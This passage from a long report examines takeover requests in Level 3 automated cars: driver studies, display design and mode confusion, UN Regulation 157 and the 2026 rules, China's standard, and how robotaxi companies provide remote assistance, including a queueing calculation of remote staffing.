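The strongest demand for reasons comes from the Dutch driving assessors whom Bazilinskyy and colleagues put in a Wizard-of-Oz car. The assessors train driving examiners for the national licensing authority. Each sat in the back at a dummy steering wheel, in front of a screen with a live view of the road, while a professional driver drove from the front. A tablet showed one of five states:

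- white: manual driving
- purple: the automated system is available
- blue: the system is driving
- orange, with a sound: non-urgent takeover request
- red, with a sound: urgent takeover request

An experimenter changed the screen with a concealed keyboard. The assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests, and four of the urgent ones followed a non-urgent request. They also took control 43 times without a request, often because the car was leaving a large gap or holding up traffic.

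When a request came without a visible danger, the assessors were confused and looked for its cause. One wondered whether the system had reacted to a motorcyclist. Another asked "What am I doing wrong?" and eventually guessed that traffic lights had triggered it. A driver who doesn't know the reason for a request can't tell whether to prepare for an emergency or simply drive on. Some of the confusion came from the experiment, because the experimenters were allowed to issue requests at random.

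The assessors stayed as attentive as if the system were Level 2. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that driving tests should cover this kind of monitoring, along with looking all round after a takeover request, searching for its cause and confirming which mode the car is in. They also note that a test of about 30 minutes couldn't show whether someone would stay attentive on a long automated drive.

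Eight experts can show what good practice looks like, but not what most people will do. One assessor attributed the experts' alertness to professional habit, and another doubted that ordinary drivers would check their mirrors as often. Thinking aloud may have made the experts more analytical, and they knew that the car was a simulation. The four experimenters also used somewhat different standards for issuing takeover requests. A language model sorted the transcripts into themes, and other models produced similar ones. This makes the summary more credible, but the sample is still small.

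### Pausing the film

A car can display the request on the device that the user is already looking at, or stop the film or game. Sending the request to a smartphone shortened the average takeover time from 3.78 to 3.44 seconds in one study that Kim reviewed, but the difference was not significant. All the drivers also got a sound and a dashboard message, so the phone alert gave them little extra warning. In another study, drivers trusted the system more when the request appeared on their device.

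Interrupting people earlier may work better. In a 2019 experiment with 53 people, the car replaced the film with a view of the road every 30 seconds. Viewers took over sooner and knew more about the traffic around them. But few people would enjoy a film interrupted that often, and being free to watch one is much of the reason for buying a Level 3 car.

Kim advises against blocking devices unconditionally and recommends research on whether blocking helps in an emergency. There is still a good case for pausing a film once, at the moment of the request, because this removes the temptation to finish a scene and the user can resume the film later. During an early notice, a caption is probably enough. Pausing works only on the car's own screens and on devices connected to it. It doesn't stop the user from reading a book, and a user whose phone screen goes blank may still be holding the phone.

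### Letting go of the wheel

A system can hand over the steering all at once or gradually. In the roadworks experiment in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), pressing the brake immediately switched off the automation and gave the driver control of both steering and speed. This rule is easy to explain and produces a clear record of who was driving. But a driver who touches the brake in surprise also becomes responsible for the steering, and may not have both hands free.

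In a gradual transfer, the system keeps some force on the wheel and reduces it as the driver steers more firmly. The closest evidence is George's simulator experiment, in which shared steering helped drivers correct a failure. But those drivers were already supervising the car, so the benefit may not carry over to someone who has just looked up from a film. During a gradual transfer, there are also a few seconds when neither the driver nor a court could easily say who was steering.

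A third option is to require a deliberate action, such as holding two buttons. This prevents accidental takeovers, but drivers can get the action wrong. In the on-road study in Kim's dissertation, some drivers put their hands on the wheel and assumed that was enough, and others released the buttons too soon. The dissertation reports 19 such failures, 16 with a display that did not explain the buttons and 3 with one that included the words "Press and hold buttons". These counts are unreliable because the same figures also appear beside a different error. Even so, a request should include the instruction if drivers are unlikely to guess the action.

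A reasonable compromise would be for the system to keep steering until it detects both hands on the wheel and a deliberate input, and then to hand over completely with a clear signal. An emergency swerve or hard braking by the driver would have to override this procedure at once.

### False alarms

A system sensitive enough to detect nearly every problem will also issue takeover requests when nothing is wrong. Suppose a car drives through 1,000 stretches of road, 10 of which it cannot handle. If it detects all 10 but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 990, it will issue about 30 requests, 20 of them false. If designers make it less sensitive, so that it wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent, the false requests fall to about 5, but it may miss one of the real problems.

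Missing a real problem is usually worse than a false alarm, so designers will tend to accept more false alarms. But users then learn to doubt the requests and may respond more slowly to a real one. They may also mistake justified requests for false alarms. A failing sensor is a good reason to take over, but users see no change in the road, just as the assessors who could find no cause saw none.

An early notice helps here because a mistaken one only makes the user glance up, whereas a mistaken emergency alarm could make them brake hard in front of a lorry. The car can also slow slightly while it checks what it has detected. When it cancels a notice, a short message such as "lane clear, no need to take over" would show the user that the system had not failed.

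### Mode displays and mode confusion

Users also have to know whether they or the automated system is driving before and after a request. Hua and colleagues describe how the three systems sold so far show this. In the Honda, lights come on at the centre of the steering wheel and above the navigation screen, and the glovebox glows blue. Mercedes-Benz and BMW use turquoise lights on the steering wheel to show that the automated system is driving. This is a sensible place for the light because users have to reach for the wheel when they take over.

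The display matters most in a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3. BMW was the first manufacturer to gain approval for such a car, a version of its 7 Series that went on sale in 2024. The car steers and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead at both levels, so they feel much the same, but the person has to keep watching the road only at Level 2. Mistaking Level 2 for Level 3 is more dangerous than the reverse, because the person may stop watching when they still need to, rather than keep watching when they could be reading.

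Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, observed mode confusion on a public road. Sixteen commuters drove a Volvo around Gothenburg for about 45 minutes. They could drive manually or use a real Level 2 system, and on certain stretches a hidden driver in the back seat simulated a Level 3 system. Before setting off, they heard an explanation like one a buyer might get at a dealership.

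Five of the 16 drivers took their hands off the wheel at Level 2, although the system required them to keep their hands on it. They did so 11 times in total, and twice they hovered their hands near the wheel as if to test the system. Three drivers kept their hands on the wheel at Level 3, where they could have let go. Another three accidentally switched off Level 2 with the pedals, noticed only later and didn't understand why it had happened.

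All participants understood the takeover requests, but three were unsure which mode they were in after the first one. Two of the three had been using Level 2 before Level 3 and expected the car to return to Level 2, but they were driving manually. This mistake is dangerous because a driver who expects help with the steering may not steer. Some participants also tried to switch on Level 3 where it was not available. The paper gives their number as four in the text but 15 in a table, so it is unclear how common this was.

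The study was small and short, and more practice might have prevented some of these errors. It doesn't show how often owners become confused after a year with the same car. Drivers who take their hands off the wheel at Level 2 may also be deliberately testing the car or disobeying instructions, rather than confused. But the drivers made these mistakes within an hour of an explanation, and people who borrow or hire a car are likely to get less instruction than that.

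Better displays can solve part of the problem. Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding*, showed pictures of Level 2 displays to 1,080 people who had used such systems. When the display showed an icon of hands on a wheel and the words "Keep hands on steering wheel", 94.4 per cent correctly answered that they had to hold the wheel. With the icon alone, 87.8 per cent answered correctly, and with no reminder, 82.5 per cent did. These figures are probably too high for real traffic, because the survey's introduction had just told respondents to keep their hands on the wheel. Showing the lane and the car ahead on the display had no significant effect on whether people understood who was controlling the steering and speed.

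Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, conclude that interface design alone will not fix the problems in how drivers understand and use these systems. Training helps, and so does a consistent rule about what follows a takeover. A survey that Kim and colleagues cite found that drivers would rather go from Level 3 straight to manual driving after a takeover request. Always ending a takeover in manual driving would surprise a few drivers the first time, but they would not have to remember which system was on half an hour earlier. A manufacturer could also prevent the confusion by offering only one of the two levels on a given type of road, though this would leave drivers without assistance whenever Level 3 was unavailable.

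### Requests that adapt, and cars that talk

Several recent experiments adapt the request to the situation. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) reports two simulator studies. In one, 37 people had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over, with a countdown shown on the simulated road. In the other, 29 people always had 7 seconds, and the warning appeared either in their line of sight or on a tablet beside the wheel. Gomaa and colleagues recommend giving drivers more time and a head-up display for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and less time and a lower display for hazards in simple surroundings.

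The second half of that advice is hard to accept. The study that varied the time budget included no hazards, so it isn't evidence that drivers facing a hazard do better with less time. The two studies also defined complexity in opposite ways. The first classed city streets as complex because they were busy, while the second classed them as simple because traffic was slower than in the country. The participants were in their mid-twenties on average, so the results are a weak basis for designing takeover requests for older drivers.

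Spoken requests are also common in current research. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), a voice asked drivers, some of whom were doing a memory task, to take control because of either a pedestrian or a crash. Other researchers have used language models to talk to users long before any request. Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, tested a conversational agent with 40 people on a test track. The agent checked in with them and drew their attention to their surroundings to counter the fatigue of having nothing to do. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Driver Assistant*, used road conditions to trigger spoken and on-screen advice about when users should adjust what they were doing. They report that it kept drivers attentive with less mental effort.

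If the car's conversational agent talks with the user about the road, a takeover could be easier because the user would already know something about it. But the conversation would take away some of the freedom that Level 3 offers, and people may stop listening to a car that talks a lot. The takeover request should therefore have fixed wording and a sound that the agent never uses for anything else, and the agent should be silent once the request begins.

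### A request for roadworks, second by second

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 100 km/h while its user watches a film on the central screen. The car's map shows cones closing the right-hand lane 1.5 kilometres ahead, or 54 seconds away. The design below issues the takeover request 30 seconds before the car reaches them.

| Time | Distance left | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1,500 m | A soft chime, then a voice and a caption on the film: "Right lane closed ahead. Get ready to drive." | Evidence for giving a reason; judgement on timing |
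| 1–23 s | 1,472–861 m | The film continues, with a small countdown | Judgement |
| 24 s | 833 m | The film pauses. A louder chime, seat vibration and an orange display accompany the words "Take over now. Check your mirrors." | Evidence for combined alerts and the mirror reminder; judgement on the pause |
| 26 s | 778 m | A quick user has both hands on the wheel | Evidence, mostly from simulators |
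| 32 s | 611 m | About nine in ten users have switched the system off. For each of them, the display turns white and a voice confirms "You are driving." | Evidence for the time; judgement on the confirmation |
| 34 s | 556 m | If there is no response, the display turns red, the sound sharpens and the seat belt tugs | Judgement |
| 39 s | 417 m | A user who took over is watching the road normally again | Evidence from the Gothenburg study |
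| 44 s | 278 m | If there is still no response, the car begins to brake | Judgement |
| 54 s | 0 m | The car reaches the cones, unless it has stopped | Arithmetic |

The figure of nine in ten comes from UDV's simulator study. Its drivers had no early notice, so users of this design might be faster, or they might be slower because nothing looks urgent. Eriksson's slowest driver, who took almost 26 seconds without a deadline, would have seen the red display after 10 seconds and felt the car braking after 20. Gentle braking of about 1.4 metres per second squared is enough to stop the car before the cones from 278 metres away.

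No experiment has tested this exact sequence. The least certain choice is the 24-second gap between the notice and the request, which could be long enough for some users to become absorbed in the film again. A trial could compare it with a 10-second gap and with no notice, measuring takeover times and counting mirror checks and abrupt manoeuvres.

The design also depends on an accurate map. If the map is missing roadworks that went up that morning, and the car first detects the cones 194 metres away, it has 7 seconds before it reaches them, the same time that drivers had in the simulator experiment of *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025). That is too late for the early notice, so the car should go straight to the red alarm. It should also start braking at once, because a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared would stop it just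 short of the cones even if the user never looked up.

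## What happens if the driver does not take over?

If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, a Level 3 car must stop by itself. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has the most detailed rules on how it must do this. The regulation covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, which may drive only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. It took effect in January 2021, and the UN lists 57 parties to it. The Council of the EU included it among the vehicle regulations up for modification in June 2026, so some details of the 2023 text may have changed.

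### Is anyone in the seat, and awake?

Throughout the drive, the car must check that a person is able to take over. If the driver's seat is empty for more than one second, or if the user undoes the seat belt, the car must issue a takeover request. So if the user moves to the back seat to sleep, the car will issue a request and, if nobody takes over, eventually stop.

The user also has to be "available". The car must judge this from signs such as use of the controls, blinking, eye closure, or deliberate head or body movements, and at least two of these must each have shown within the last 30 seconds that the user is available. If they haven't, the car warns the user immediately, and it must issue a takeover request after 15 seconds of warning without a suitable response.

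If a user falls asleep at 130 km/h in a car that uses the longest intervals the regulation allows, the car drives about 2 kilometres before it begins to stop. It treats the user as available for 30 seconds after the last signs of wakefulness, warns them for 15 seconds, and then requests a takeover for another 10. The system keeps driving throughout, so the user's sleep causes no harm unless something fails during that time. Manufacturers can shorten the process, because the regulation lets the car classify a user as unavailable at any time, for instance as soon as their eyes stay closed.

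### What a camera can tell about readiness

Most of these signs require a camera pointed at the user's face. A camera can track the eyelids, gaze and head position, so it is good at detecting when someone has fallen asleep or slumped over. It is much less useful for predicting how well an awake person will drive ten seconds later. Someone absorbed in a film still blinks and shifts in the seat, and could pass the availability test for the whole film, because "available" in the regulation means roughly awake and in position.

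Under the regulation, the car separately tests whether the user is attentive when they take the wheel. The user passes if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head mainly towards the driving task; any of these is enough. This is a better test because it concerns what the user is doing at the moment of the handover. But it detects only where the user is looking, and they may not yet have understood what is there. UDV's simulator study suggested that many drivers look at the road well before they check the mirror, so a user who took the wheel after 4 seconds could pass the test without knowing what was behind the car.

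Cameras also mistake available users for unavailable ones. Dark sunglasses may hide the eyes, so the car has to rely on movement and use of the controls, and a user who is sitting still provides little of either. If the car can't monitor two signs, the regulation requires the same warning as for an unavailable user. This mistake is safer than failing to detect an unavailable user, but frequent warnings will irritate people who are wide awake. They may also teach some users to move their heads every so often without thinking about the road.

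### From the request to the stop

The regulation calls the takeover request a transition demand. For a planned event, such as reaching the motorway exit on the user's route, the car must issue the demand early enough to come to a stop before the exit if nobody responds. For a fault or an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the car must issue it as soon as it detects the problem.

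The takeover request must combine a visual signal with sound, vibration or both, and show a picture of hands on a steering wheel. The law also requires films and other entertainment on the car's own screens to stop at once. The warning must escalate and include vibration within 4 seconds, sooner than in the roadworks sequence in the previous section. The system keeps driving in the meantime. It may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it, for example because something is blocking the lane.

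The table shows the case of a car travelling at 130 km/h whose user never responds. The car is assumed to hold its speed until the minimal risk manoeuvre begins, at the earliest moment the regulation normally allows, and then brake at a constant 4 metres per second squared (m/s²).

| Time since the request | Distance covered | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | Visual signal with sound or vibration; the car's screens stop showing films |
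| 4 s | 144 m | Latest moment for the warning to escalate and include vibration |
| 10 s | 361 m | The minimal risk manoeuvre begins, with hazard lights and a more urgent warning |
| 13 s | 451 m | The car, now at 87 km/h, may normally start to change lanes to reach a safer place |
| 19 s | 524 m | The car is stationary; the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on |

The user can still take over while the car is braking. Once it has stopped, it may not move off again without manual input, and the user can't switch the system back on until they have restarted the car.

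A takeover request can end only when the system switches off or the minimal risk manoeuvre begins. If a lorry blocking the lane drives away three seconds after the request, the car can't cancel the request and carry on. Every false alarm therefore ends with the user driving or the car starting to stop, which is a strong reason to avoid false alarms.

The regulation includes safeguards against accidental takeovers. A user who brakes in surprise, with no hands on the wheel, slows the car and triggers a takeover request, but the system keeps steering. The pedals switch the system off only if the user is also holding the wheel. Steering overrides the system only above a certain force and duration, and the threshold must account for whether the user is attentive. This should help people who flinch and grab the wheel, as some Level 2 users reported doing in the interviews described earlier.

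Once the system is off, the car is not allowed to switch automatically to continuous assistance with steering or speed. This rule addresses the mode confusion that two of the Gothenburg drivers had after a takeover request. The car is still allowed to correct the steering for a while, gradually reducing that help. Regulators may relax the rule for newer systems. In December 2025 Germany and the UK proposed allowing an automated system to fall back to assisted driving, according to *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. That would give some help to a driver who is slow to take over, but it would bring back the doubt about who is steering.

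The car may overrule the user in one situation. If it detects that the user's input is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or suppress that input.

### Sudden obstacles and serious faults

The 10-second rule only limits how soon the minimal risk manoeuvre may begin. It does not guarantee that users will have 10 seconds before they reach a hazard. If an obstacle appears 3 seconds ahead, the system itself has to deal with it, using what the regulation calls an emergency manoeuvre. The car performs this manoeuvre when braking at less than 5 m/s² would no longer prevent a collision. It may then brake as hard as it can, or swerve if that is at least as safe, and the system keeps driving afterwards.

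The regulation requires the car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates. A system approved for 90 km/h must detect obstacles at least 75 metres ahead, and one approved for 130 km/h at least 150 metres ahead. In the earlier collision, the lorry was 100 metres away, and stopping in that distance from 90 km/h takes only 3.1 m/s² of braking. A car that held its speed would therefore have broken the rules regardless of what the user did.

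If a serious fault occurs, such as brake failure, a sudden loss of tyre pressure or the loss of an essential control unit, the car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately and brake harder than usual. Under the regulation, a car with such a fault may fall short of some requirements but should still aim for a safe handover. These faults should be very rare, but they are when a Level 3 system depends most on its user, who may have much less than 10 seconds to take over a car that is also harder to control.

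### Stopping on a motorway

During a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². The time and distance it needs follow from its speed v and deceleration a:

time = v / a = 36.1 / 4 ≈ 9 s

distance = v² / 2a = 36.1² / 8 ≈ 163 m

where 36.1 metres per second is 130 km/h. Someone following one second behind, who takes two seconds to react, would have to brake at just over 5 m/s² to avoid hitting the car. That is firm braking, though most cars can manage it on a dry road.

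The danger continues after the car has stopped. Another driver approaching at 130 km/h, who reacts in two seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², needs about 181 metres to stop. On a straight, empty road the hazard lights are visible from much further away than that. Round a bend, or behind a van that changes lanes at the last moment, the approaching driver may have far less distance in which to stop. The person in the stationary car may also be asleep or ill, and unable to move it or get out.

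At 60 km/h the same stop takes about 4 seconds and 35 metres, and a driver coming from behind needs only about 56 metres to stop. Motorway traffic at that speed is usually queueing, so drivers behind are more likely to expect a stop. The regulation therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, so that it can head for a hard shoulder or the slowest lane. To change lanes safely, the car has to monitor traffic approaching from behind as well as the road ahead.

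Even such a car may stop in a live lane, because the regulation requires the safest stop that circumstances allow and the shoulder may be missing or occupied. The outcome would be worse if the automation instead switched off after 10 seconds with nobody holding the wheel, because the car would soon leave its lane.

### The UN rules of 2026

Regulation No. 157 covers only lane-keeping systems on motorways. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, including systems with no fallback user, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The Forum adopted two texts with largely the same technical requirements because countries belong to two different treaties.

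Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 has no direct effect on cars. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains that each country is expected to start its own process for bringing a GTR into national law, and must give reasons in writing if it decides it can't. The United States, which has no type approval, belongs to the treaty that covers GTRs.

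UN Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals, is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

Both texts distinguish features that need a fallback user from features that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security software, they require the system to verify that any fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' term for a stable, controlled stop.

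The new rules differ from No. 157 mainly in how a manufacturer proves that its car does all this. At a UN meeting in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the new rules rely less on strict tests with a pass mark than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) and monitoring of cars in use, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. This approach suits rules that have to cover both a motorway car and a city robotaxi, but a safety case is harder for an outsider to check than a 4-second limit. Some fixed figures may remain. The late edits to the GTR in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) include a proposal to put 4 m/s² in a table on fallback stops.

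Where the car should stop is also under discussion. In April 2026, SAE objected to draft guidance suggesting that one kind of automated driving feature could meet a lower standard for its stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE wanted all automated driving features to aim to stop in a safe and legal location after leaving their operational design domain (ODD), whether or not they rely on a fallback user.

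### The changes proposed in October

In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation in Brussels, proposed amendments on the handover. GlobalAutoRegs summarises each one. Several would add to the new rules what No. 157 already requires of lane-keeping systems.

| Proposed for the 2026 rules | Regulation No. 157 |
|---|---|
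| If the time runs out and the user is not suitably engaged, end the handover and bring the car to a stop | Minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 s after the request |
| Give signals of more than one kind throughout, and escalate them if the user is slow to re-engage | Visual signal plus sound or vibration; escalation within 4 s |
| Suspend activities that the car offers only during automated driving | Films and similar activities on the car's screens stop at the request |
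| Require the user to be in position to drive, to look at several relevant areas and to have responded appropriately | Hands on the wheel and one sign of attention |
| Reduce the system's control gradually as the user takes over, and increase it again if the car becomes unsafe | No gradual handover, though steering corrections may fade out afterwards |

The proposal on engagement is the most useful of these. A glance at the road followed by a glance at the mirrors is better evidence of understanding than a fixed stare ahead, and a deliberate response is better evidence than eye movements. The proposal would also drop the new rules' requirement that the user touch the steering wheel, and require only that they be in a position to operate the controls. This makes sense for vehicles with other kinds of controls, but in an ordinary car, hands on the wheel are still a simple and visible sign that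 someone intends to steer.

Gradual transfer is more debatable. George's simulator experiment suggests that shared steering can help a driver correct a failure, and a system that can take back control would protect a user who oversteers in the first second. But it could also resist a user who is swerving for a good reason it hasn't detected. The proposal does at least make the system responsible for keeping the car safe until the handover is complete.

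Under another amendment, an advance notice would not start the handover. A car could then warn its user about roadworks a minute ahead, and presumably withdraw the notice if the road turned out to be clear. If the user started a handover but was not engaged, the system could cancel it and carry on driving. It would have to tell the user that it had done so, and why.

None of these proposals is law. The UN group discussed its programme for the next phase of the rules in Sydney in October and planned to meet again in The Hague in December. The UK has asked the group to clarify what counts as a mitigated risk condition and what should happen after the car has stopped.

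### China's standard

China has written its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, which applies from July 2027. At the UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said that the standard was based on the draft GTR but added more detailed provisions to fit the national system. A manufacturer that has prepared for the UN rules should therefore be familiar with the basic sequence of a readiness check, a request and an automatic stop.

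The extra detail will probably matter most when manufacturers have to prove that a handover is safe. Under the UN approach, a manufacturer has to persuade an authority, whereas a detailed standard gives inspectors specific requirements to check, which are easier to enforce and harder to dispute. However, manufacturers may tune a car to pass the tests, and the requirements can become outdated as the technology changes. A car sold in both Europe and China may also need two sets of evidence, even though UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents the global rules as a way to prevent fragmented national approaches.

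### Is Level 3 a workable role?

Critics of Level 3 object that users must suddenly drive well after long periods of doing nothing, and that the better the system is, the less practice they get. Being able to turn away from the traffic is the main thing a Level 3 system offers its buyer, but even supporters of the new rules are uneasy about this. The German motoring club AvD welcomed the rules but warned that automated systems must not tempt people to turn away for long periods, according to Auto-Medienportal's *AvD begrüßt einheitliche Regelung für automatisiertes Fahren*.

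The rules no longer depend on every user being quick, because the car begins to stop if the user has made no input after 10 seconds. Suppose 100,000 cars each issue one request a day, and takeover times follow the illustrative distribution from earlier, with a median of 3 seconds. About 800 users a day would not respond within 10 seconds, and without the automatic stop, nobody would be driving their cars. By 19 seconds, a car that had been travelling at 130 km/h would be stationary, and only about 11 users would still not have responded.

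The real number of full stops would almost certainly be higher, because drivers who are asleep or ill don't follow that distribution, and because a driver's first input doesn't complete the handover. The calculation also leaves out drivers who respond in time but drive badly. An automatic stop doesn't help someone who has switched the system off and then pulls out in front of another car.

Whether a user can workably serve as the fallback depends heavily on speed. In a slow motorway queue, the system can stop for almost anything, a failed handover ends in a short stop among slow traffic, and a user who takes over clumsily is unlikely to do much damage. All three risks are greater at 130 km/h. A manufacturer can compensate with sensors that see further, backup brakes and steering, and the ability to reach the hard shoulder reliably. But a car with all of that is close to Level 4 on the motorway,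 so the manufacturer would have little reason to keep the user awake as a fallback.

### The market record

The same dependence on speed helps explain why Level 3 has sold badly. Honda leased only 100 of its Level 3 cars, in Japan from 2021. BMW's system cost about €6,000 and works at up to 60 km/h, while Mercedes-Benz raised its limit to 95 km/h in Germany. The user of such a car can watch a film in a traffic jam but has to drive once the road clears. In 2026 both German companies retreated from Level 3, and press reports attributed this mainly to weak demand and high costs.

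Those reasons are commercial and are not evidence that users failed to take over. They don't show that Level 3 is safe either, because so few cars have used it. If human drivers cause one death per 500 million kilometres on motorways, a Level 3 fleet would have to cover about 1.5 billion kilometres without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no worse. That would take 75 years if 10,000 cars each drove 2,000 kilometres a year with the system on.

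In December 2025, China's industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 cars for trials on specified roads: a Changan model at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and an Arcfox at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. The first users were fleet companies rather than private buyers. The approvals show that a regulator considers the driver's role manageable under tight conditions, but they are little evidence of how private owners will respond to takeover requests after two years with the car.

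Carmakers that leave Level 3 mostly sell hands-free Level 2 systems instead, which fall under a separate United Nations regulation for driver assistance, No. 171. These systems have a clear commercial case because they need less expensive equipment and can work on more roads. The safety case is weaker because people must supervise a car that rarely requires intervention, and the system is not required to keep driving safely for 10 seconds while the person looks up.

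## Who watches over a vehicle that has no driver?

A Level 3 car that has stopped by itself usually has someone in the driver's seat who can drive it away. A robotaxi may be empty, or its passenger may not know how to drive, so the company that runs it needs a way to help remotely. Whether anyone is watching over the vehicle depends largely on how much the remote staff can see and do, and how many vehicles each of them covers.

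### Four kinds of remote support

Regulators have not yet agreed on what to call this help. The draft of UN Regulation No. 185 uses the word "remote" 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises four categories that the UK proposed to the UN working group in October 2026. Remote termination disables an automated driving feature until someone withdraws the order. In remote fleet management, staff observe vehicles but do not drive them. The other two are remote assistance, in which the ADS drives, and remote driving, in which a distant person does. SAE makes the same distinction between them.

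The UK wants countries to agree on definitions first, without adding new requirements. It suggests that later rules might cover what an automated driving system must do when expected remote support does not arrive, as happened with hundreds of robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025.

### One request, from the blocked lane to the answer

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American companies how their remote staff work. All seven, including the driverless lorry operator Aurora (2026), replied with letters that describe this work in some detail.

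Suppose a removal van blocks the lane outside a hotel. The ADS detects that it can't continue as planned, stops the robotaxi and sends a request. At Motional, the remote agent receives views from the outside cameras, a description of the situation and the ADS's proposed plan. The agent can't see or hear inside the cabin. At Waymo, software passes each request to a free agent who is certified for that type of question, so the person who answers has probably never dealt with this car.

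The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to reach the outer lane. The ADS then checks the suggested path against what its sensors detect at that moment. If a cyclist is coming up in the outer lane, the robotaxi waits. If remote help can't solve the problem, the robotaxi stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

Waymo says its agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. The ADS resolves most requests by itself before the agent replies. Motional uses the answers to train its software, and reports that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent. That is progress on one type of problem, but these figures are shares, so the total number of requests may not have fallen.

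### What delay costs

In remote driving, the person sees the road slightly late and the car receives each command slightly late. The car covers this distance in the meantime:

distance = speed × delay

Motional's link takes about 300 milliseconds to carry information to the agent and 80 to carry it back. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a car travels 4.2 metres in the first 300 milliseconds and 5.3 metres over the full round trip. Motional's staff don't drive the cars, but if they did, the 5.3 metres would be added to the 14 metres a car covers while a driver takes one second to react.

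Neumeier and colleagues tested 28 people in a driving simulator in 2019 and found that a delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make their driving worse. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation, uses this result as a benchmark. It also points out that no research or federal standard has established how much delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

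Tesla is the only one of the seven whose staff may drive a vehicle remotely in service, and then only as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. At that speed, a car travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay, which is tolerable if it is creeping out of a junction. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle, but the company had never used it outside training when it wrote to Markey.

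Delay matters less in remote assistance because the ADS keeps control and the vehicle is often stationary. But the scene may have changed by the time the agent answers, so the ADS has to check the answer before using it.

### What the companies disclose

The table combines the companies' letters with the figures for delay that Markey's office obtained, some of them in later correspondence.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Working conditions or training | One-way delay |
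|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Recertification every six months | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Tesla | Texas and California | About 7.5 hours of active work per shift | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | United States | Regular breaks | 333 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | About 60 days of training | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| May Mobility | Michigan | A 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
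| Nuro | United States | Regular drug tests | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | 12-hour shifts | Not disclosed |

About half of Waymo's agents work overseas, and they need a driving licence that is valid in the Philippines rather than an American one. Markey's office considers this a safety risk because the rules of the road differ. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in local American road rules and leaves collisions and other emergencies to a specialist team in the United States. This partly answers the objection, but even a routine question can depend on knowing the local rules.

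None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles need help. Waymo also withheld its ratio of staff to vehicles as a trade secret, but a company blog post (Waymo, 2026) allows a rough estimate. In February, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 vehicles. There were fewer active vehicles per agent whenever some of the fleet was parked or charging.

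Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, was more open. In November 2023 it said that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time and that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. By those figures, each assistant was busy 30 to 80 per cent of the time. At Waymo's ratio of one agent for every 43 cars, helping each car even 2 per cent of the time would keep an agent busy 86 per cent of the time, so Waymo's cars presumably need less help than Cruise's did.

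### Why a normal day is a poor guide

A staffing ratio works only while vehicles need help at different times. Suppose 10 agents serve 300 robotaxis, and each answer takes an agent 20 seconds. Together they can answer 30 requests a minute. Every car stands still from its request until the answer, then drives for a while before it needs help again. The numbers are invented, but standard queueing formulas then give these results:

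| Driving time between requests | Agents busy | Average time standing per request | Cars standing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 min | 49% | 20 s | 5 |
| 12 min | 81% | 24 s | 10 |
| 5 min | 100% | 5 min | 150 |
| 2 min | 100% | 8 min | 240 |

On a normal day, represented by the first row, the agents are idle half the time and nobody waits. Even when requests become much more frequent, as in the second row, the average wait rises by only four seconds. But once the agents are always busy, the time that cars spend standing depends on how fast the agents can work through the whole fleet:

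time standing = cars / answers per minute − driving time = 300 / 30 − 2 = 8 minutes

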